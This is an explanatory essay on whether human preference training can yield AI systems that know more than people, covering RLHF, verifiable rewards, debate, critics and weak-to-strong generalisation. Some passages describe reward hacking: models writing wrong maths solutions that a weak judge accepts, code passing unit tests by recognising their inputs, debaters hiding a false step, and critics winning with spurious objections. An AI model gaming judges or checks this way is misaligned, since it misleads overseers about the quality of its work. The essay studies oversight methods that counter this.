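# Can human preferences train AI systems that know more than people do?

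## How preference training works, and what it means to exceed human knowledge

Preference training shapes an AI system by asking people which of two outputs is better and then adjusting the system to produce more of what they choose. A preference is a person's judgment that one output or outcome is better than another. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies apply to the language models behind chat assistants. It is still used at the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Developers also want AI systems to find things that no person knows, and the people judging those outputs may be wrong about them.

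Suppose a user asks whether a litre of humid air weighs more than a litre of dry air at the same temperature and pressure. One answer says humid air is heavier because it has added water. Another says dry air is heavier because equal volumes of gas hold equal numbers of molecules, so each water molecule in humid air replaces a heavier nitrogen or oxygen molecule. The second answer is correct, but a judge who doesn't know the rule about equal volumes, and who remembers that humid air feels heavy, will probably choose the first for reasons that sound sensible.

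A chemistry textbook would put this judge right. The harder case is the one where nobody has written the textbook yet.

### From comparisons to a score

RLHF begins with a language model that can already produce passable answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a less preferred one.

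In preference training, labellers (the workers who judge outputs) compare answers because marks out of ten are less reliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had tried marks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Two good labellers would use the scale differently, scores bunched around 7 and 8, and the same labeller's standards shifted as the model changed. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, but they only rank answers against each other. The winning answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and both answers in a pair may be false.

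People are far too slow to judge every output during training, so engineers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people will like the answer. With this method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

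The link between the scores and the human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and exp is the exponential function. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is about 75%, so the reward model predicts that three judges in four will choose A. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their points.

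Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A probability of 75% gives a loss of about 0.29, while a probability of 25% gives a loss of about 1.39 and leads to a larger correction.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. If three judges in four choose the humid-air answer, a perfectly fitted reward model scores that answer 1.1 points above the correct one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but when most judges share a mistake, more labels only make the reward model more likely to learn it.

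Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. So a reward model predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would have. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the labellers were right. Ouyang and colleagues themselves described the procedure as fitting the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

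### Training the model against the score

Once the reward model exists, the main model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training pushes a model to increase is its training target. In RLHF it is usually the average, over many prompts and answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

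In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The engineers choose the number β, which controls how strongly the expression penalizes moving away from the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model, so the second term is a drift penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a term that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

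The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on human judgments of only the kind of text that the language model already writes. Its scores for very different text are guesses. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using a reward from a program trained to recognise positive product reviews. The model filled its continuations of a novel with strings of cheerful, disconnected words. With the penalty, it wrote readable sentences. But the penalty preserves fluency whatever the reward favours. In another run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and the model ended up writing fluent text of exactly the kind that the labellers had been told to rate lowest.

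This training target can turn a moderate majority among the judges into near-unanimity in the model, whether the majority is right or wrong about humid air. In the best possible solution, given by Ziegler and colleagues, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their scores differ by 1.1. If β is 1, the trained model gives the favoured answer about three times as often as the other, which matches the three judges in four who preferred it. If β is 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, the ratio becomes exp(11), or about 60,000 to one. Real runs rescale the scores and stop short of the ideal solution, so the actual ratio will probably differ.

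The formula also gives some reason to hope for discoveries. At β = 0.1, a score advantage of about 1.4 is enough to offset million-to-one odds against an answer. A brilliant answer that the starting model hardly ever gives could therefore become its usual answer, provided that the answer comes up during training and the reward model scores it highly. The reward model will not score it highly if people do not recognise it as brilliant.

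### Rewards from a check

Some tasks do not need a judge's opinion because a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF training target but replaces the reward model with such a program. An answer that passes the check earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns zero. The program may compare a number with an answer key or run code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works as intended. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this method is now the dominant way to build models that reason at length, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason this way without any human preference data.

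Verifiable rewards differ in how much someone must know beforehand. An answer key works only if a person or program has already found the answer, so it can train a skill but cannot confirm a discovery. Unit tests require less knowledge, because whoever writes them needs to know what a program should do but not how to write it. Proof assistants, such as Lean, require even less. This software checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It can therefore certify a theorem that no human has proved, even if no human has read the proof.

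Most questions, however, come without a checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible but concedes that this mostly doesn't work for open-ended helpfulness. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) say reliance on human feedback is growing for the same reason. Rubrics offer a middle ground between the two kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on these lists of criteria, which an imperfect grader applies to each answer, and calls such tasks semi-verifiable because grading them involves taste.

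The effects of the two kinds of reward also overlap more than their definitions suggest. In experiments on fairly small models, *Where and What to Reward* (2026) found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with verifiable rewards. But on open-ended tasks, the gains from verifiable rewards levelled off, and further improvement needed a reward model. AI judges measured the open-ended gains, and their verdicts reflect preferences in their own training data. The mathematics result is firmer, because mathematical answers are right or wrong whatever a judge thinks. Preference rewards can apparently draw out abilities that no labeller was checking for, but this result does not establish whether they can do so when labellers' verdicts work against those abilities.

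### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. This applies to every reward described so far. Exam results, for example, are a useful measure of a school until its funding depends on them and teachers start to drill the exam. The pressure is stronger in machine learning because the training algorithm tries huge numbers of outputs and keeps whatever scores well. In the same book, Lambert calls the result over-optimisation, meaning that the model learns too much from one reward and gets worse at other things.

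Goodhart's law can apply at two points in RLHF, because developers want good answers but collect a judge's preferences, then train on a reward model's predictions of those preferences. Some outputs score well with the reward model but would not please the judge, such as the nonsense from the unpenalised run. Fresh comparisons and a drift penalty help with these, because the judge can see the fault and the reward model can learn from the correction. Other outputs please the judge but are still bad, and fresh comparisons repeat the judge's error. Ziegler and colleagues saw a mild version of this second problem when labellers preferred summaries copied from an article to summaries written by people, perhaps because copied text is quick to check for accuracy.

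Programs that check a model's answers are also measures that can be gamed. For example, code can pass its unit tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, without solving the problem. Grounded rewards, which measure an action's effects in the world, carry the same risk.

### Three ways of exceeding human knowledge

"Knowing more than people do" covers situations that call for quite different treatment.

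People can sometimes judge a result they could not have produced. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. They could not see how to write a reward for the movement by hand, and people have trouble demonstrating anything with a body so unlike their own, but anyone can tell whether a robot has landed on its feet. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, says a main reason to collect preferences is that judging is far easier than generating. In this example the machine performs better than people, who still understand what they are judging.

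In other cases people can judge a result only through an instrument, an experiment or a checker. For example, dry and humid air look the same, but a sensitive balance can show that a litre of dry air at room temperature is about a hundredth of a gram heavier than a litre of fully humid air. A judge with access to the balance does not need an opinion about the weight of air, but does need reasons to trust the balance and to think that the weighing answers the question. Similarly, a mathematician can use a proof assistant to check a long formal proof, but must still judge whether the formal statement correctly expresses the intended claim.

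There are also results that nobody can judge yet. A theory may differ from its rivals only in predictions that no existing instrument can test, and a research programme may need twenty years before anyone can tell whether it was worth starting. New instruments can make a judgment possible. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never find out. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from the dark lines in its spectrum. Until such results can be tested, judges who prefer one to another are guessing which will turn out better, and preference training teaches the model from those guesses.

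One result can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, software may confirm that a proof is valid even though mathematicians cannot explain why it works or tell whether it will lead to further results. So it matters exactly what people are judging when they state a preference.

### What a preference might settle

A preference might settle what to aim for. The person who asked about humid air may want a one-word answer or a lesson on gases, and a laboratory may want a cheaper battery more than a lighter one. The wishes of the people concerned are plainly relevant to these choices.

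People's preferences might also be used to judge what is true, but how reliable they are as evidence can vary widely. Ouyang and colleagues studied tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers could check those answers against the text. The person judging the humid-air answers has no such text, so their preference reflects a belief they formed elsewhere.

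Another question is what counts as understanding. Suppose two replies correctly say that humid air is lighter than dry air, but one quotes a table of densities and the other explains that water molecules displace heavier ones. Most people would say that only the explanation tells them why. It is hard to see who else could judge this, since the understanding is supposed to be theirs. Yet the false answer that humid air is heavier also makes people feel they understand.

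Ordinary preference data mixes different reasons for preferring an answer. Lambert's lecture lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste among the things that a reward model combines into one number. How they trade off depends partly on instructions to labellers that users never see. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who picks the humid-air answer may have wanted something short, believed the physics, or found the reasoning easy to follow, but the reward model gets the same label in each case.

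## The view that human judges can guide a more knowledgeable system if they are given help

The judge who picked the wrong answer about humid air was working alone. Given a second model's explanation that water molecules are lighter than the nitrogen and oxygen molecules they replace, the judge could have looked up the weights and chosen the other answer. Several developers of preference training, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, think this kind of help can let people judge answers far beyond their own knowledge. Researchers call the methods for providing it scalable oversight. They hope AI systems will provide most of the help, so that it improves as the systems being judged improve.

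### Judging is often easier than producing

People can often recognise good work that they could not have done themselves. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". This matters for discovery because a system that copies people will rarely do much better than they do, while a system that people only judge can try things nobody would have suggested. Their example was Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, but a person could have supplied the same reward, since anyone who knows the rules can count the score.

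The classic example of training on human preferences is a simulated backflip, which Christiano and colleagues taught a program using only 900 comparisons between clips a second or two long. In the driving game Enduro, a program trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's score. The latter struggled because it hardly ever overtook a car by chance, whereas human labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. But in the game Q*bert, training on human feedback never got the program past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

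Leike and colleagues named yes-or-no questions as an exception to their assumption, because someone who sees only the word "yes" has to work out the answer to know whether it is right. They thought an explanation would fix this, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. But explanations don't always help. The judge preferred the bad answer about humid air even though both answers came with explanations.

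So the judge may also need someone to attack the explanation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and can judge others, such as the backflip, from the result. Harder tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for the judge to notice, so another system has to point them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be a mistake that someone else must expose, and harder tasks can need more rounds of this.

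### Critiques and smaller questions

The simplest help is a written critique, in which a model reads a question and an answer and lists what might be wrong with the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the critic attached each comment to a quoted piece of the answer so that a person could see where to look. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew what a good critique should find. They also noted whether a critique included bugs that didn't exist, a serious fault because it can lead a judge to reject a correct answer.

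*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. It also reports that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are better critics themselves. The case for critiques therefore depends on models' ability to criticise improving as fast as their answers become harder to criticise.

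Another approach is to break a question into parts that a person can judge. Whether humid air is heavier than dry air depends on how many molecules a litre of each holds, and how much a water molecule weighs compared with nitrogen and oxygen. A judge can look up each of these and combine the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions by giving easier sub-questions to a model. Engineers then train a new model to imitate the person and the model working together, and the person uses that new model to answer even harder questions. Leike and colleagues proposed a similar method for judging, in which models trained on tasks people can evaluate help them evaluate the next, harder task.

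Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on algorithmic problems, which divide neatly into smaller ones. Other questions may not, and knowing how to divide them can take expertise that the judge lacks. Someone who doesn't know the rule about equal volumes of gas is unlikely to ask how many molecules a litre holds. The model would have to suggest the sub-questions as well as answer them, and the judge would have to trust that it had left nothing out.

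Even unstructured help can be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable model while answering difficult questions. People with this help did substantially better than the model alone, and better than people without it.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed setting two copies of a model against each other. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because an equally capable opponent will expose a lie. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

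In one of their examples, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of either place's merits. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, this one line of argument is evidence about all the arguments they could have made, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the opening move.

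A counting problem shows how far this help might go. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. The judge cannot count them, but the debater must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If those counts add up to 78,499, at least one is wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to check the sums and test that number.

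Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result, using a computer program as the judge. A program limited to calculations that finish reasonably quickly can solve the problems in a class called P by itself, those in NP by checking solutions that someone else proposes, and those in PSPACE by judging debates between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of the transcript. These theorems apply to ideal debaters and a judge that makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues called the comparison with human judges an analogy.

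Their first experiment also used a program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters arguing for different digits chose them. The debaters could not fake the pixels they revealed.

### Debate with human judges

The first tests on people were disappointing because debate did not help judges choose the right answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one written argument for each of two possible answers. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges had up to five minutes with the text and some selected extracts. They were right about 75% of the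 time without the arguments and 72% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result by hiding the text from the judge. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this arrangement, called consultancy, as a worst case of RLHF, where a judge hears from one expert who may be misleading them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation.

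The mistakes support the same conclusion. In about half of the failed consultations, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. About half of the failed debates involved an honest debater who overlooked good evidence that a better debater would presumably have found. But when GPT-4 argued, the advantage of debate disappeared.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models debating the same kind of story, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultations and 60% with no help. The team also selected arguments purely for how well they persuaded a judge, with models rather than humans as the judges. Judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This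 is probably the best evidence for the view, because it means pressure to please the judge can favour true answers when an opponent can reply.

The gain depended on the verified quotations, however. Khan and colleagues point out that without them a debater could invent a different story. Much of the gain may also have come from debaters showing the judge evidence that it could not look up itself. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues admit that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. But when the adviser could choose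 which answer to defend, the judge was just as likely to believe a wrong choice as a right one. Judges caught more of the wrong choices when there was an opponent.

Recent experiments have moved from stories to claims about the world, on which judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people with sceptical views both became about seven percentage points more accurate after reading debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments, with 507 participants in all, on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate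 improved their accuracy, but a single adviser did not.

Percentage of correct verdicts by human judges:

| Experiment | Who argued | No arguments | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | people | 75 | not tested | 72 |
| Michael and colleagues | people | near chance | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | near chance | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | language models | 60 | 78 | 88 |
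| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | language models | 63 | 59, when the adviser contradicted the judge | 70 |
| Carro and colleagues | language models | 41 | 49 (separate group, starting at 51) | 58 |

Carro and colleagues' result is the closest of these to the case that matters, because non-experts judged scientific claims and there was no hidden text to quote from. Judges who had read a debate between capable models were still wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate did not reliably help them, which is a problem for anyone planning to use them in place of people.

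Two studies also bear directly on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments, for example to be longer or to use more jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models talked to people one at a time. The models were as persuasive when defending falsehoods as when defending truths, unless the person was already confident of the truth. The advantage of truth was also smaller for models than for human persuaders. Those conversations had no opponent to expose a lie, so they don't refute the claim about debate, but they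 suggest that any advantage truth has in a debate must come mostly from the opponent.

### Training with a critic or a checker

Most of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge decide. The original proposal was to train models on the verdicts, which puts much more pressure on the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results for debaters trained this way. On easy questions, debate was no better than giving the judge two separate advisers, one for each answer. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after debates, against 62.0% with the two advisers.

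Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate because the judge was biased towards length, so the team had to impose a word limit. They describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy also rose but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

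A full debate may not be necessary. Elasky and colleagues tested critics with AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

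Prover-verifier training is meant to make the answer itself easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied it to school mathematics. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. In some rounds the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in others for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The verifier learns to spot errors from the incorrect solutions, so when the prover is rewarded for correct ones, it has to write them clearly enough for a weaker but more careful model to follow.

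A model trained to be easy to check ends up less accurate than one trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check. Such a translator could be very useful for discoveries, provided that it reports the real reasons behind the solution. However, training the verifier in the school-mathematics experiment required knowing which solutions were correct, and nobody knows this for a new discovery.

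### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate has a theoretical weakness called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater may build an argument with many steps, only one of them false, and arrange it so that neither side can find the false step. The opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate how a debater can hide a lie that its opponent knows is there. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the debater divides the numbers in that span into a million ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of those million statements is false. The opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime with the Miller–Rabin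 test, and so knows that one of the statements is a lie. But there is no known practical way to find the factors of such a number on an ordinary computer, and a judge who examines one range at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one.

In this case the opponent could tell the judge about the Miller–Rabin test. The worry is about subjects with no such shortcut. An honest expert's argument can also have many steps that the expert cannot check individually, so the judge can't reject every such argument.

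*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* responds by having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one. For the million ranges, the opponent could give each statement a 999,999-in-a-million chance. Those estimates look generous, but together they imply about one false statement, which is enough to defeat the argument. To win, the first debater would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which is impossible without knowing where the false step is, so the obfuscation now hurts the debater who created it. The guarantee covers only arguments that survive small errors in these estimates, and some correct arguments may not.

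In earlier theoretical work, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, researchers designed debates that an honest debater can win with modest computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Both replies are mathematical. They show that some forms of debate can withstand obfuscation, but not how often real scientific arguments meet their conditions.

### Learning past the supervisor's mistakes

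In weak-to-strong generalisation, by contrast, the supervisor gets no help. People give the best labels they can, mistakes included, and hope that a stronger model trained on them will be more accurate than the labels. This can happen if the model already has the relevant ability from its earlier training and needs the labels only to learn which task people have in mind.

To study this, researchers let a small model play the part of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. Engineers train the small model on correct labels, then train a large model on the small model's labels. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

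PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, and the large student trained on the supervisor's labels is right 75% of the time. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers exactly scores 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

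Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 with a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2. When an extra training term rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. But on reward modelling, where the student had to learn human preferences between chatbot answers, it typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Because RLHF depends on reward modelling, they concluded that RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

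A low score is not a problem when the label records what people want, because the student should copy such a label. The student should not copy a label that records a mistaken belief about humid air. But the two kinds of label look the same, so a student that has learned to overrule its supervisor's mistakes might also overrule its supervisor's wishes.

Later work has found conditions where the effect shrinks or vanishes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) had supervisors label images that were corrupted in ways they had not been trained on. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student performed worse than its supervisor. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model improved more under a supervisor of similar size than under a much smaller one. Neither result is encouraging for discovery, where the questions are unfamiliar and the gap between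 people and the system may be very large.

Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiments might overstate how well the method works. A large model may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's, because it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Its training data also includes many examples of people doing the test tasks well, but it cannot include discoveries that nobody has made.

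### Where the chain of checks has to end

All of these methods except weak-to-strong generalisation end with a check the judge can do alone, such as reading a genuine quotation, testing one number or looking up the weight of a molecule. The view holds only if the truths that matter can be linked to such checks by steps a person can follow, and if the models can find those steps.

Irving and colleagues gave a simple example of a missing chain. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The composition of the Sun posed a similar problem before the work of Kirchhoff and Bunsen. Even brilliant debaters in 1835 could not have settled the question, because they had no evidence to show the judge. Once debaters could point to dark lines in sunlight and matching lines from an element in the laboratory, a careful listener with no training in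 chemistry could follow the argument. Khan and colleagues similarly expect AI debates about physics to rely on experimental data.

A chain of reasoning can also be too long for anyone to follow, as with some computer-checked proofs, and then the judge has to trust the software. Choosing between two twenty-year research programmes is even harder. Debaters can expose bad arguments on both sides, but the judge still has to guess which programme is better.

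## The view that rewards should come from consequences instead of human verdicts

A judge who cannot tell which of two ideas will work could try both and see. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mostly this way, by acting and measuring what happens. Silver, who helped create AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, are leading figures in reinforcement learning. They accept that RLHF has been very effective but object that people usually state their preferences too early, before anyone knows how things turned out.

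### The ceiling on performance

Silver and Sutton call such an early verdict prejudgement. An expert prejudges when approving an experiment that an AI system has suggested, or when picking the best of several suggestions, without seeing any results. Their argument has three premises:

1. Preference training makes a system more likely to do what its raters favour and less likely to do what they mark down.
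2. The raters give their verdicts before they see the consequences.
3. Some strategies that the raters mark down would have better consequences than the ones they favour.

It follows that preference training steers the system away from those better strategies, and that nothing in the training reveals the mistake.

Suppose an AI system proposes two recipes for an alloy. Three out of four metallurgists prefer the familiar recipe, but the unfamiliar one would make a stronger metal. Preference training can amplify this majority, so the system may end up proposing the familiar recipe almost every time. Casting both alloys and pulling them until they break would show in an afternoon which is stronger.

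The usual example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert commentators took for a mistake. Kahn (2026) points out in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that human raters might have given it a thumbs-down.

Silver and Sutton sometimes claim more than the argument supports. They say that prejudgement "usually" creates a ceiling, but they also write that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", which the premises don't show. People recognised a good backflip although they could not have programmed one, so the ceiling depends on what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can produce. Help can raise it further, for example if a critic explains to the metallurgists why the odd recipe should work. Weak-to-strong generalisation might also raise it a little. The ceiling is hardest to pass when most raters share an error that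 no argument available before the test would expose.

### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton propose replacing prejudgement with grounded rewards, which measure the effects of an agent's actions. (An agent is an AI system that acts to achieve a goal.) An agent looking for a stronger material could earn rewards for tensile strength, the pull a material withstands before it breaks, or for Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness. An agent meant to reduce global warming could earn rewards for lower carbon dioxide levels, and a language tutor could earn them for its pupil's exam results.

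Some of these signals depend on human opinion more than others. Teachers write and mark exams, so a tutor trained on the results learns to produce what examiners reward. For the material, Silver and Sutton suggest taking measurements from a simulator. This costs less than testing real samples, but a simulator calculates strength from physics that people already know. If an alloy is strong for a reason missing from that physics, the simulator will underestimate its strength just as a metallurgist would, and only a test on a real sample will show the error.

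A grounded reward can also come from a person. Silver and Sutton's example is someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty. The report is grounded because it describes the recipe's result. A pastry chef who reads the recipe and says the cake will be good is prejudging, despite knowing far more about baking. The chef could be wrong about how the batter will bake or what this person likes, and the person eating the cake doesn't have to predict either. Reports of tiredness after exercise or pain from a headache are grounded in the same way. So the ceiling argument applies only to feedback that people give in advance. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites".

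By this standard, the feedback behind the simulated backflip was largely grounded, because people watched clips of what the robot had done. Feedback on a chatbot's answers is harder to classify, because it depends on the agent's job. A user who reports that an answer about humid air was satisfying is describing a real effect of the answer, so the report is a grounded reward if the agent's job is to satisfy users. If the job is to get the physics right, the same report is still a prejudgement, because nobody has checked the answer by weighing the air. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes "likes" and sales alongside accuracy and error rates. An agent rewarded with likes would be learning from consequences, but it might go on wrongly telling people that humid air is heavier.

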